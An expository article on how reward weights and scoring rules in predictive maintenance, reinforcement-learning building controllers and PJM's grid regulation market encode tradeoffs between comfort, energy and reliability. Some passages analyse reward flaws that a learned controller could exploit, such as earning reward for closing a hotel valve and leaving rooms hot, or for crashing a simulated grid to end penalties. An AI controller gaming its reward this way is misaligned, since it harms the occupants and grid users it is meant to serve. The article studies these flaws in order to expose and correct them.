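Dhande and colleagues nevertheless reject the rules for practical use, because so many inspections would overwhelm maintenance crews. If so, a false alarm costs more than the assumed $500. The rules catch eight more failures than the causal model, saving $160,000, but raise 289 more false alarms. The causal model becomes cheaper if each false alarm costs more than about $554.

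The comparison between causal and correlational models is less informative than it looks because the causal model was given much of the answer. The dataset's documentation defines several types of failure by the same quantities that the team calculated, such as tool wear multiplied by torque, and engineers rarely have such definitions for a real machine. In a revised version from February 2026, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, saved the most, at 70.8%, compared with 66.4% for the causal model.

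Tuning a model to minimise cost did not always reduce it either. When the team chose the logistic regression's threshold to minimise cost on the training data, the model caught one more failure in the test but raised 142 more false alarms, and the total cost rose by $51,000. The team blames poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that many machines the model rated as high-risk did not fail.

### Savings in service

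A good accuracy score can also hide a loss in a real business. McKinsey's *Establishing the right analytics-based maintenance strategy* describes an equipment maker whose product needed servicing about four times a year, at around $1,500 each time. The company learned to predict a quarter of its breakdowns with 85% accuracy. Each correct prediction saved roughly $150, a little over 10% of the servicing cost, by avoiding overtime and rush deliveries. Managers expected to save more than a million dollars a year.

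The model had a false-positive rate of about 10%, which McKinsey considers excellent by most standards. If that means one alarm in ten was false, nine correct alarms would save about $1,350, less than the full price of one needless service. If the rate means that a tenth of the checks on healthy machines raised an alarm, the loss would be larger, because most machines are healthy on most days. The company could still profit by checking each alarm cheaply before sending anyone, or by using the model only where a breakdown costs much more than a visit.

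Accurate predictions can also fail to save money because they don't show what a maintenance visit would change. A pump may be certain to fail whether or not anyone greases it. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) estimates how many failures and overhauls each machine would have at different levels of maintenance, and picks the level with the lowest total cost. On data from more than 4,000 real maintenance contracts, its schedules were more cost-effective than those from ordinary supervised learning. These savings are estimated from past records, and the estimates are reliable only if the records show why some machines received more maintenance than others. If technicians greased the noisiest pumps most but didn't log the noise, the method could underestimate how much greasing helps, because the pumps that got the most grease were already in the worst condition.

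## Weights and constraints in building controllers

The reward for a learned building controller sets an exchange rate between occupants' comfort and the energy the building uses. A score for failure predictions similarly sets how many false alarms are worth one missed failure, even if nobody wrote that number down. Designers can set the controller's exchange rate with a weight, or they can make comfort a constraint. A constraint removes the rate from the formula, but the software often still contains it.

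### The price of one degree

Sinergym is a free software framework in which researchers train controllers on simulated buildings. *SINERGYM* (2024) gives its default reward, which many studies have copied or adapted:

reward = −ω × λP × power − (1 − ω) × λC × degrees outside the comfort band

The reward has two penalty terms, one for power use in watts and one for discomfort in degrees, so its highest possible value is zero. The energy term has weight ω, a number between 0 and 1, and the comfort term has weight 1 − ω. The constants λP and λC scale watts and degrees so that neither term dominates.

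Suppose a room is one degree too cold and the controller can fix this by drawing more power. The extra power lowers the reward by ω × λP for each watt, and the extra degree raises it by (1 − ω) × λC. The two cancel out when:

extra power = (1 − ω) × λC ÷ (ω × λP) watts

The reward's weights on comfort and energy set how much power the controller can use to correct one degree and still increase its reward. If heating the room would take more power than that, the controller earns more reward by leaving people cold.

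With illustrative scales of 0.0001 per watt and 1 per degree, an ω of 0.5 makes one degree count as much as 10,000 watts. Drawing that much power for an hour uses 10 kWh, which costs $1.50 at 15 cents per kWh. Raising ω to 0.75 reduces the equivalent of one degree to about 3,300 watts, and lowering it to 0.25 increases the equivalent to 30,000.

When ω is 0.5, the weights cancel and only the scales matter. These three rewards all give comfort and energy "equal" weight:

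| Scale for power | Scale for temperature | Price of 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per kilowatt | 1 per °C | 1,000 W |
| 0.0001 per watt | 1 per °C | 10,000 W |
| 0.0001 per watt | 1 per °F | 18,000 W |

*A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control* (2023) says that ω is 0.5 by default so that both penalties have equal weight. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues go further in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), calling this linear formula "the most equitable reward definition" and describing an ω of 0.5 as seeking "a complete balance" between comfort and power. They add that the scaling factors must be precise, and later say that they chose them empirically, which may cause slight inaccuracies. But no measurement could make the factors precise, because their ratio is a judgment about how much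 energy a degree is worth.

The results show roughly what that judgment was. In a simulated data centre in a cool climate, a rule-based controller almost never left the permitted temperature range, so nearly all of its penalty came from energy. It drew 6,620 watts on average and received an average reward of −0.331, which implies a scale of 0.0001 per watt. If the scale for temperature was 1 per degree, one degree outside the range counted as much as 10,000 watts. In the study's simulated 464 m² office, heating and cooling drew between 3,200 and 5,900 watts on average under the best learned controller. If the same scales applied there, the "complete balance" gave one degree more weight than the whole system's average power.

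$1.50 an hour seems cheap for warming 20 people in a cold office by a degree, but the formula doesn't include the number of people or the size of the building. In a flat with a 2,000-watt heater, a weight of 10,000 watts per degree means comfort always outweighs saving power. In a tower whose plant draws two million watts, the same weight means the controller should let everyone be a degree too cold to save just over half a percent of the power.

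The linear form also involves a value judgment, because it treats four degrees of discomfort for one hour as equal to one degree for four hours. Manjavacas and colleagues decided against Sinergym's exponential alternative because it makes temperature deviations count for more than increases in power. Someone who thinks severe cold is disproportionately bad would choose the exponential form for the same reason.

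The data centre also shows that a weight can't express a strict limit. A learned controller there drew 366 watts less than the rule-based one, but it let the temperature leave the permitted range 30% of the time, compared with 0.003% for the rule-based controller. Its reward was still slightly better. At a weight of 10,000 watts per degree, saving 366 watts offsets an average deviation of nearly 0.04 °C, so a controller can improve its reward by leaving the range often by tiny amounts. In the hot climate, this controller never went more than 0.7 °C over the limit. Whether that matters depends on whether the limit is a rough guideline or the point at which equipment is harmed. Manjavacas and colleagues suggest more conservative controllers for buildings where safety requires the temperature to stay in range.

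A published weight can also mislead people who try to reuse it. Manjavacas and colleagues use ω for the weight on energy in their formula, but for the weight on comfort when they vary the weights. A reader who put their "ω = 0.25", meaning 25% for comfort, into the formula would give each degree of temperature nine times the intended weight relative to energy.

Stating the weight on comfort in watts would avoid this. Brusey and colleagues did so for their car cabin, writing that "a 1% improvement in comfort is equivalent to 300 W". Their penalty is all or nothing, so the controller is penalized as much for a passenger outside the comfort band as for using 30,000 watts, whether the passenger is half a degree outside it or ten. A carmaker who reads this can object that the penalty is too high, or that ten degrees should count for more than half a degree.

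### Weights chosen by trial

Researchers rarely derive their weights from a price. A 2025 review by E. Togashi covered 79 studies and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial, according to *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026). Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) report from the same review that most rewards suit one problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates.

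Choosing a weight by trial means training a controller and adjusting the weight until the results seem acceptable. The advantage is that a temperature record is easier to judge than an abstract number. But the researcher decides what is acceptable, and usually publishes only the final weight. The tenants of a real building could not tell whether a slightly higher weight would have made them much more comfortable for little extra energy.

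Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) needed a reward that would work across 6,000 simulated buildings. In *Building2Building*, they divide the comfort and energy terms by constants that depend on the type of building and on how well a conventional controller performs. This keeps the two terms at a similar size, so one weight can be used for every building. It also makes how much each degree counts depend on the conventional controller's performance. If that controller leaves people in one type of building twice as uncomfortable, and the comfort constant doubles as a result, each degree there counts half as much, and people with bad heating would get less protection than people with good heating.

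Their comfort term also averages the squared temperature error over all zones. In an office with 15 zones, one room three degrees off adds as much to the penalty as nine rooms each one degree off. This protects the worst rooms better than a linear penalty would, but each room counts for less as the building gets bigger.

Other designs change the weights over time. Sinergym offers a reward that adjusts the weight on discomfort according to occupancy. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues vary the weights on comfort and energy with the outdoor temperature, so the same chilly room may be worth heating on one day but not on another. An occupant would need to know the weather to understand why.

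Controllers trained with the same reward can differ in how comfortable they keep people. Ziadi and colleagues trained two algorithms on the eight Moroccan houses, using the same reward formula. One used 6,034 kWh in a year and the other 8,126 kWh, but the first left the median zone with about 3,900 more degree-hours outside the comfort band, where a degree-hour is one degree of deviation for one hour. If that zone was typical, the first controller saved about 0.07 kWh for each extra degree-hour of discomfort. Anyone willing to use more energy than that to avoid a degree-hour should therefore prefer the second.

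Ziadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms, one of which learns cautiously while the other explores the edges of the comfort band. So an auditor who wants to know how a controller affects people has to measure the temperatures as well as read the weights.

### Comfort as a constraint or a cost

A building controller can treat comfort as a weight, which sets how much money a degree of temperature is worth, or as a constraint, which sets a level of comfort to maintain whatever the heating costs. In a cold snap, a controller with a weight may let the house cool because heating has become too expensive, while one with a constraint keeps heating. The choice therefore determines whether the risk of bad weather falls on the people inside or on whoever pays the bill, who may be the same family or a landlord.

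Liebeskind and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated house in Brussels with 192 m² of floor, a 15-kilowatt heat pump, underfloor heating and no cooling. A family of five lives there, and the comfort band is narrower when they are at home. The team tested model predictive control and two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. They ran each one with comfort as a weighted term in the objective, at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, and with comfort as a constraint.

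Their weights convert easily into prices. They measure the heat pump's electricity use in units of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day, which for this house is an average of 4,000 watts. A weight of 1 therefore prices a degree at 4,000 watts, and the twelve weights run from 80 to 8,000 watts. These are the results at the largest weight and with the constraint, averaged over three two-week tests:

| Controller | Comfort treated as | Energy (kWh/m²) | Degree-hours outside the band |
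|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback control | Setpoint | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Model predictive control | Cost | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Cost | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | Cost | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| Model predictive control | Constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Constraint | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Constraint | 2.76 | 12.7 |

At the largest weight, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use. Changing comfort from a term in the objective to a constraint raised energy use by 7% for model predictive control and by 30 to 33% for the learning algorithms. The change also reduced discomfort by 11 to 43%. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does.

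This conclusion is fair for energy, but the choice of algorithm mattered more for comfort. At the same weight, the learned controllers left the family with about twice as many degree-hours of discomfort as model predictive control. The algorithms also differed considerably at some of the lower weights, which fits the results from the Moroccan houses.

The constraint was also not absolute, so the study in effect compared a large weight with a much larger one. A test could start with the house outside the band, and the house has no cooling, so no controller could always stay within the limits. In those cases the software applied a very large weight. For model predictive control it was 1,000, or four million watts per degree. The learning algorithms raise their own weight during training for as long as they predict violations of the limits. In every run it rose to the team's cap of 100, or 400,000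 watts. A higher cap would probably have meant using more energy. Liebeskind and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the constraint as equivalent to a large weight.

The full range of weights is more useful to someone choosing how heavily to weight discomfort against energy use. Most of the change happened between about 200 and 1,600 watts per degree. At the lowest weights, the best plan was not to heat at all, which left 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort. Model predictive control started heating at a weight between 280 and 430 watts per degree.

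To see why the change is so sharp, suppose keeping a house one degree warmer takes another 300 watts of electricity. If the controller's objective weights each degree below the band at 200 watts, it never heats the house, however cold the family gets. At 400 watts, it heats the house right up to the edge of the band. A small difference in the weight can therefore determine whether the family has heating, while raising the weight from 4,000 to 8,000 watts changes little.

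Further comfort then takes much more energy. Between 200 and 1,600 watts, avoiding one degree-hour of discomfort took less than 0.6 kWh. Replacing the largest weight with the constraint took 13 kWh per degree-hour with model predictive control, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. A family with a newborn might find that worthwhile, but most people would probably rather wear warmer clothes.

Some improvements require no such choice. With the constraint, model predictive control used 8% less energy than ordinary feedback control and left far less discomfort. It could heat the house in advance because it received forecasts of when the band would narrow. Half of the ordinary controller's discomfort came in the two hours after the band changed. However, the study used perfect forecasts and covered only one house in one climate, so real savings may be smaller.

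### The commercial cooling trials

DeepMind, Google and Trane had already tried the constraint approach on real buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two sites. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The algorithm was similar to one that Google had used to cool its data centres.

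The reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step, so comfort had no weight in it and affected decisions only through limits. At each step, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of plant settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It discarded those that broke a limit or seemed likely to, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

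The learned controller and Trane's rule-based system ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The team left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane's system was a strong baseline, since engineers had tuned it for the trial. But the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings were smaller in hotter weather and at higher demand, when the equipment had little capacity to spare.

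The team wanted to turn the limits into penalties based on how bad it would be to break each one, but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". The facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every rule in advance, let alone in mathematical form. After many discussions, the list came to 59 constraints on the controller's commands and 24 on the readings that followed. The controller could never break the constraints on commands, but the team allowed small violations of the constraints on readings, which depended on predictions.

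Some of the limits proved too tight. At times they conflicted and left the software with no permitted action. At other times, Trane's system took actions that the learned controller wasn't allowed to take, or both controllers broke the same limit. The team worked with Trane to relax the limits. If the plant had been breaking a limit for years without trouble, the written limit was probably stricter than anyone needed. But people may also have been uncomfortable and not complained, or complained to someone else. Relaxing a limit because it prevents savings is a judgment about comfort and energy, just like lowering a weight.

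Luo and colleagues report that occupants were as comfortable as before. They infer this from how well the plant kept to the managers' limits. This evidence is indirect, because a patient in one room of the clinic can be too hot even when the chilled water is at the right temperature.

Later trials have also saved energy. Liebeskind and colleagues cite one in an occupied house, where model predictive control saved 18.1% and a learned controller 20.9%, a difference too small to show which was better. The review of field demonstrations by Khabbazi and colleagues found average cost savings of a similar size among the more reliable studies. Taboga and colleagues view that review less favourably, pointing to inconsistent savings and little information on installation costs. Ali and colleagues also plan to use alternate days once their hotel system controls real valves. The system has been giving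 advice since September 2026, but nobody can yet calculate its potential savings because the energy meter has not been repaired.

These trials provide less evidence about the tradeoff between comfort and savings. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, studies that compare learned controllers with model predictive control treat comfort in only one way for each method. A 20% saving might therefore come from better control or from a formula that gives comfort less weight.

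### Discomfort in an empty building

Google's building simulator, sbsim, includes a digital copy of a two-storey office in Mountain View, California. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes the simulator's reward, which gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.4 each. Each of the three terms is scaled to a magnitude between zero and one.

Cost and carbon both rise when the building uses more energy. If they rise in step, energy has a combined weight of 0.8, four times that of comfort. Going from perfect comfort to the worst discomfort on the scale then reduces the controller's reward as much as raising energy use by a quarter of its full range. If relieving the worst discomfort would take more energy than that, the controller gets more reward by leaving people uncomfortable. Counting energy twice can be justified, since the tenant pays the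 bill and other people suffer from the emissions. But a designer who thinks of the three goals separately may not notice how little weight comfort has.

The comfort penalty is also zero whenever the building is unoccupied, whatever the temperature. This avoids wasting energy on empty rooms, but the reward then includes no penalty for letting other things that need warmth, such as water pipes in winter, get too cold. Whether the building is warm when people arrive in the morning also depends on how far ahead the controller looks, because heating it beforehand uses energy now and prevents discomfort only later.

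Li and Zhang found that the controller gave less weight to future rewards than its settings suggested. The learning software discounted them, as learning algorithms usually do, multiplying them by 0.99 for every five-minute step. The simulator multiplied them by another 0.9. With the combined factor of 0.891, discomfort two hours away counts for only about 6% as much as discomfort now, instead of the 79% that 0.99 alone would give. If a building takes two hours to warm up, the controller gains little reward by starting on time, and the first people to arrive will be cold. The low weight on their comfort came from two default settings in different pieces of software.

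None of this did any harm in the test, a simulated mild day in July. Running the plant at its lowest settings all day kept everyone within the comfort band and cost $35.51, compared with $41.27 for the building's ordinary schedule. Li and Zhang tried several other weights and a longer horizon, and in most cases the cost barely changed. When they raised the comfort weight to 0.4 and lengthened the horizon, the controller heated the building in advance and the cost rose to $38.49, although the default controller had already recorded no discomfort. A cold week in winter would better test whether a comfort weight of 0.2 keeps occupants comfortable.

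### The closed valve

The reward in Ali and colleagues' hotel system had a more direct problem. The system's valves let chilled water into the units that cool the rooms, so shutting the valves saves energy but lets the rooms get hot. Most of the units are small fan-coil units, whose reward leaves out energy use. The reward for the larger air-handling units includes a penalty for using more energy than a target, and the original formula also allowed a bonus for using less.

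With weights of 0.4 on comfort and 0.6 on energy, the worst discomfort subtracts 0.4 from the controller's score. Suppose the energy target is 0.8 units and each unit saved earns a bonus of one point before weighting. Closing the valve uses no energy and adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The controller then scores +0.08 for a sweltering room, but zero for a comfortable room that uses exactly the target amount of energy. Ali and colleagues therefore set the bonus to zero.

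Removing the bonus reduces the incentive to keep the valve closed but doesn't eliminate it. The penalty for exceeding the energy target remains, and the target is strict, set at the energy use that the unit exceeded in 95% of its active periods. For an ordinary air-handling unit, each unit of energy above the target reduces the reward by 1.5, so cooling that takes more than about 0.27 units above the target loses more reward than leaving the rooms as hot as they can get. For a unit that supplies fresh air, the reduction is 0.9 per unit and the break-even point is about 0.44 units. Opening the valve also incurs a separate, smaller penalty.

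The two-degree cap on the comfort penalty worsens the problem because, beyond that point, cooling a room slightly does not reduce the penalty. In simulations for a second hotel, one version of the controller spent between 11% and 51% of its time beyond the cap.

Ali and colleagues supplement the reward with fixed rules that limit how fast the valves move, and with software that automatically takes a unit away from the learned controller when the measured rate of comfort violations reaches 60%. In a simulated test on one unit, the learned controller reduced violations from 57.4% to 42.3%, so the threshold may be close to the rate guests already experienced under the old controls. If so, it would prevent the new system from making rooms much worse but would not require it to make them comfortable.

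## Signals, scores and rewards in grid control

The original reward for the hotel's valves would have given a controller points for leaving guests hot. The payment rules of a large power grid once had a similar fault, although they involved no machine learning. PJM Interconnection runs the transmission grid and the wholesale electricity market across 13 US states and Washington, D.C. For several years it scored and paid batteries for following a signal that sometimes had them draw power during a shortage.

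### Area control error

All the large generators in the eastern half of North America turn in step, at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency falls. Many operators share this grid, and each uses area control error (ACE) to measure how far its own area is out of balance. Bhattacharjee, Benner and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment of Regulating Reserve Product Bifurcation in PJM*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

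ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency) − meter error

B is the area's frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. Suppose an area has agreed to export 1,000 MW but exports only 900, the frequency is 59.98 Hz, B is −1,000 and the meters are accurate:

ACE = (900 − 1,000) − 10 × (−1,000) × (59.98 − 60) = −100 − 200 = −300 MW

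The negative sign means the area is short of power. It is 100 MW behind its own schedule, and the other 200 MW is its share of restoring the frequency, regardless of which area caused the drop. If B were −500, that share would be 100 MW and the neighbours would have to do more. ACE therefore depends on a decision about how much each area owes the others.

To bring ACE back towards zero, PJM buys a service called regulation. Power plants, batteries and some large electricity users agree to follow an automatic signal, which PJM can update every 2 to 10 seconds, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2024). FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, oversees US wholesale electricity markets.

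### A signal built for batteries

In 2009, the power company AES approached PJM about connecting a large battery. Benner (2015) recounts in *A Brief History of Regulation Signals at PJM* that PJM first sent the battery a signal like those it used for power plants. PJM often held such signals at their maximum or minimum for long periods. A plant with fuel can follow them, but the battery ran flat or overcharged. PJM then developed RegD (the D stands for "dynamic"), a signal for devices with little storage. It responded quickly to ACE and then returned to zero, so that a battery gave out as much energy as it took in over a short period. The signal achieved this balance within 15 minutes 95% of the time. Slower plants followed a separate signal, RegA.

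PJM had good reasons to want batteries. *Energy Storage in PJM* (Lee, 2017) cites a national laboratory's estimate that one megawatt of fast regulation, even if it lasted only 15 minutes, could replace about 1.4 MW from a hydroelectric plant or 2.2 MW from a gas turbine. In 2011, FERC's Order 755 required grid operators to pay for regulation partly by performance. The payment had to reflect a resource's mileage, the total up and down movement of its output, while it followed the signal accurately.

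PJM introduced the two-signal market in October 2012. PJM's *Regulation Redesign Phase 1* (2025) says each resource received a performance score based equally on accuracy, delay and precision. All three compare the resource's response with the signal, so a resource could get a perfect score whether or not the signal suited the grid at that moment. Investors built batteries quickly, and by August 2016, Lee reports, PJM's region had 46% of the power capacity of all grid-connected battery projects operating in the United States.

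### One battery in a 15-minute shortage

Suppose PJM is short by a steady 100 MW for 15 minutes and a 1 MW battery is following the fast signal. To end the period with no net energy, the battery has to take back in the second half what it gave in the first:

| Minutes | Battery | Energy | Remaining shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7.5 | Supplies 1 MW | 0.125 MWh out | 99 MW |
| 7.5 to 15 | Draws 1 MW | 0.125 MWh in | 101 MW |

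The battery gets a perfect score even though the average shortage is 100 MW, the same as with no battery. Its output rises by 1 MW, falls by 2 and rises by 1 again, for a total movement, or mileage, of 4 MW. A plant that supplied 1 MW throughout and then stopped would do more good but have a mileage of only 2 MW. Paying by mileage therefore rewards the battery for the half of its work that made the shortage worse.

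The battery could not have supplied power for the whole 15 minutes. Benner gives a typical ratio of four megawatts of power to one megawatt-hour of storage, so a 1 MW battery holds 0.25 MWh. If it starts half full, so that it can charge or discharge, it is empty after 7.5 minutes. It could have stopped there, which would have cut the average shortage to 99.5 MW. Recharging instead prepares it for the next shortage, which is sensible if the present shortage ends soon but harmful if it continues. Under the original signal, the battery recharged in both cases.

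The real signal moved more smoothly than this but had the same fault. PJM's *Problem Statement Example(s)* (2015) describes an hour on the morning of 20 October 2014 when ACE was between −760 and −200 MW. The slow plants were already supplying their maximum regulation, about 210 MW. The fast resources went from supplying about 286 MW to drawing about 170 MW. Total regulation thus fell from roughly 496 MW to 40 MW while the area was still short of power.

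Fast resources made up 75% of regulation in that hour, which was unusual. Benner reports that between June 2014 and June 2015 their share exceeded 70% in only 0.05% of hours, about four hours in the year. But it exceeded 42% in about a quarter of hours, and PJM told FERC that at times hundreds of megawatts of fast resources were hindering its control of ACE.

Most of the capacity that qualified for the fast signal did not need the signal to return to zero. PJM's 2015 figures list 420 MW of hydroelectric plant and 136 MW of batteries and other storage. Benner explains that hydroelectric plants began to qualify in 2014 and that the payments encouraged them to take part. A plant with water behind its dam can usually keep generating for much longer than 15 minutes, but if it followed this signal it would stop helping when a battery would have needed to stop.

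PJM's dispatchers sometimes overrode the signal by hand, typically forcing it back to full output. This drained the batteries until they could no longer follow the signal, so their scores fell. A battery could therefore score lower because it had run out of energy doing what the grid needed.

### Balancing before neutrality

PJM first limited how much fast regulation it bought. It compared fast and slow resources using a "benefits factor", which estimated how many megawatts of slow regulation one more megawatt of fast regulation could replace. The factor fell as the fast share rose and reached zero at 62%, which capped the fast share at that level. According to FERC's *Order on Contested Settlement* (2020), PJM lowered this cap to 40% in December 2015 and set a rule that in effect lowered it to 26.2% during certain morning and evening hours.

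PJM used the factor to choose resources but not to pay them. If the factor was 2, a megawatt of fast regulation counted as two towards PJM's requirement, but PJM paid for only one. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, found that when the factor was below one, PJM generally overpaid fast resources for what they contributed. This gave owners a reason to keep offering more of a service that PJM already had too much of.

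In January 2017, PJM changed the signals. PJM's *Conditional Neutrality* (2016) explains that the old fast signal returned to zero "regardless of impact to ACE", while the slow signal did not account for the fast one. Under the new design, the software estimated how full a typical battery would be and moved the slow plants to help it recharge. If the area needed 100 MW, for example, slow plants might supply 150 MW while batteries took in 50 MW. When a large imbalance left the slow plants with no spare capacity, PJM suspended the recharging and used both plants and batteries to reduce ACE. The new design also aimed for neutrality over 30 minutes instead of 15.

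Two weeks after the change, PJM's *Signal Implementation Review* (2017) reported that fast resources' scores had fallen slightly on average, and by more for some than others. In April, the Energy Storage Association (ESA), a trade body, complained to FERC, and the developer Invenergy and another group filed a second complaint. Eversheds Sutherland's *FERC Gets Another Round on Energy* summarises ESA's claim that PJM was now making batteries only charge, or only discharge, for up to an hour at a time. Owners said this pushed the batteries beyond their design limits, damaged equipment and reduced their income.

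### Whose interest the signal should serve

PJM and the market monitor argued that electricity customers pay for regulation to keep the grid in balance, and that a resource drawing power during a shortage worsens the imbalance. The monitor also maintained that the new signal respected the physical limits of fast resources and did not discriminate against them.

The storage companies replied that PJM had created the problem. PJM's *Regulation Market Issues Senior Task Force Final Report* (2018) includes the argument of Beacon Power, which ran a 20 MW flywheel storage plant. Beacon had entered a market that PJM designed to attract such resources, with neutrality as part of the design. Beacon argued that PJM had bought too much fast regulation and too little slow regulation, and that with a better mix, slow plants could carry a long shortage while the fast ones recharged. It also argued that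 removing neutrality would punish storage for having limits. Invenergy added that PJM did not make other generators run outside their design limits.

Unlike Beacon, ESA called the new signal "well designed and appropriate" but disputed the terms attached to it. In its *Comments on PJM Transition Proposal* (2016), ESA argued that the caps existed because the old signal sometimes moved the wrong way, so PJM had no reason to keep them once it had corrected the signal. ESA offered to accept a cap of 51%, halfway between 40% and 62%. It also wanted PJM to define the signals in its tariff, the rulebook that FERC reviews.

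If ESA, the main storage association, accepted a signal that put balancing first, the case for the original signal as a way to run a grid is weak. The stronger complaint is about who should pay when an operator finds that it has been rewarding the wrong thing. Battery owners had spent money to meet PJM's specification, so changing the signal overnight made them pay for PJM's mistake. But if PJM had left the signal alone, customers would have had to pay for a service that sometimes harmed them.

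In March 2018, FERC rejected PJM's new payment formula because it left out mileage, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Coming Up FERC Conference on Storage Resources in PJM* (2018). FERC also found that the signals' parameters significantly affect the terms of the service and so belong in the tariff. PJM had changed them through manuals and software, without FERC's review. FERC does not require signals to be neutral, so it objected to how PJM had made the decision.

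The parties then negotiated a settlement, which FERC approved in March 2020. For 42 months, the affected batteries would follow the 30-minute signal, and PJM would accept their regulation whenever they offered it at a price of zero. PJM would pay each battery based on the higher of its current score and its average score before the 2017 change. A battery that had scored 95% on the old signal but scored 75% on the new one would be paid as if it still scored 95%. PJM would suspend these terms for any battery whose score fell 7% or more below its late-2018 level. In return, the owners gave up the right to oppose a future single signal on the ground that it was not neutral.

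Dominion, a utility that would pay part of the cost, objected that nobody had shown what its customers would get for the money. The market monitor objected that the owners had not proved any harm. FERC accepted PJM's estimate of about $8 million over the term, or 0.0046% of PJM's billings, and judged the settlement better than more litigation. FERC never ruled on how much the new signal had damaged the batteries, so the size of the owners' loss remains uncertain.

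### A single signal, then two products

Under the 2017 design, slow plants still moved partly for the batteries' benefit. PJM (2023) proposed replacing both signals with one used only to control ACE. It acknowledged that other grid operators were adding fast regulation, but believed that "removing the accommodations for limited-energy resources" would help in future. FERC accepted the plan in June 2024, and PJM began using the single signal on 1 October 2025.

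PJM also simplified the score, which now depends only on precision:

score = 1 − average of [ |response − signal| ÷ (half the average size of the signal + half the capacity sold) ]

The old precision measure divided the error by the average size of the signal alone. Suppose a plant has sold 10 MW of regulation and is always off by 1 MW. In a quiet hour when the signal averages 2 MW, the old measure gives 1 − 1/2, or 50%, while the new one gives 1 − 1/6, or 83%. When the signal stays at 10 MW, both give 90%. The new measure therefore gives a higher score for the same error when the grid needs little regulation.

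A small battery scores lower in a long shortage. If the signal stays at its maximum for 15 minutes, the half-full 1 MW battery follows it for 7.5 minutes, supplies 0.125 MWh, then runs out and scores 50% for the period. Previously, it scored 100% while giving the grid no net help. The new score better rewards owners who install more storage.

PJM's evidence for the change was modest. Its *Single Regulation Signal Modeling and Analysis* (Moscovitz and Sweet, 2023) modeled one volatile day in December 2022. The old signals, with about 470 MW of regulation, left an average ACE of 190 MW. A single signal left 177 MW with 500 MW of regulation and 213 MW with 400 MW. Interpolating linearly between those two results gives about 187 MW at 470 MW of regulation, nearly the same as the old system, but the single signal achieved this without the fast signal's constant movement. Moscovitz and Sweet also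 argued more generally that a market goes wrong when it "rewards behavior misaligned from the need", and that using one signal tied to ACE makes this less likely.

PJM next split regulation into two products, one for raising supply and one for lowering it. It had planned the split for 1 October 2026, but *Regulation Redesign Phase 2 Timeline & Testing Update* (Olaleye, 2026) gives a revised date of 1 December. FERC approved the change, according to PJM's *Regulation Redesign Phase 2* (2026), and the split took effect on the revised date, as PJM Inside Lines' *Regulation Redesign Enters Final Phase* (2026) reports. A solar farm already producing all it can may now sell downward regulation alone, and a gas plant running at its minimum may sell upward regulation alone. A battery can offer either or both.

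Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at PJM, simulated the split for one week in each season. The average size of ACE fell by about 20% in spring, autumn and winter, but by only 9% in summer. The number of ten-minute periods in which ACE broke its limit fell from 16 to 0 in spring, but only from 203 to 202 in summer, when the grid was under most strain. The simulation assumed perfect forecasts, so the first summer of real operation will be a better test.

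PJM also had to decide how much regulation customers should pay for. Under its 2023 proposal, PJM would review the amount for each hour of the day once a year, using four measures of how well the grid performed. Each measure could raise the requirement by up to 50 MW, but only two could lower it, by 25 MW each. The requirement could therefore rise by up to 200 MW in a year but fall by only 50 MW, so a surplus, which customers pay for, would take longer to correct than a shortage. This preference for reliability is defensible, and PJM has at least published the numbers.

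### Rewards for agents that run simulated grids

Regulation deals with imbalances that last seconds or minutes. Operators also have to keep each transmission line within its limit, often by switching connections at substations to reroute power. The 2025 survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai covers research on learning agents that do this in simulation. An episode usually ends when the scenario runs out or the simulated grid collapses.

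Researchers in this field have used several kinds of reward. The simplest gives the agent a point for every step that the grid survives. Others measure spare capacity on the lines, and some subtract the cost of wasted energy and of changing generators' output. The differences matter even on a grid with two lines. Here a loading of 72% means that a line carries 72% of its limit:

| Reward for one step | Both lines at 72% | One line at 99%, one at 10% |
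|---|---|---|
| One point for survival | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over lines of (1 − loading²) | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 1 − highest loading | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The survival reward is the same for both states. The sum is slightly higher for the second, because the nearly empty line makes up for the nearly full one. The third reward is much higher for the first. An operator worried about the next ten minutes would probably also prefer the first, since a small rise in demand could overload a line at 99%. But the third reward ignores every line except the worst, so it gives the agent no credit for relieving a second line at 98%.

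The sign of the reward matters as well. Suppose a designer subtracts half a point for every five-minute step in which some line is under stress, and on a hard day this happens at every step. The agent loses 144 points if it keeps the grid running for all 288 steps, but only five if it crashes the grid after ten, because the crash ends the episode. Unless the designer also subtracts at least 139 points for a blackout, training will favour the crash. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, a blackout penalty of about 47 points is enough.

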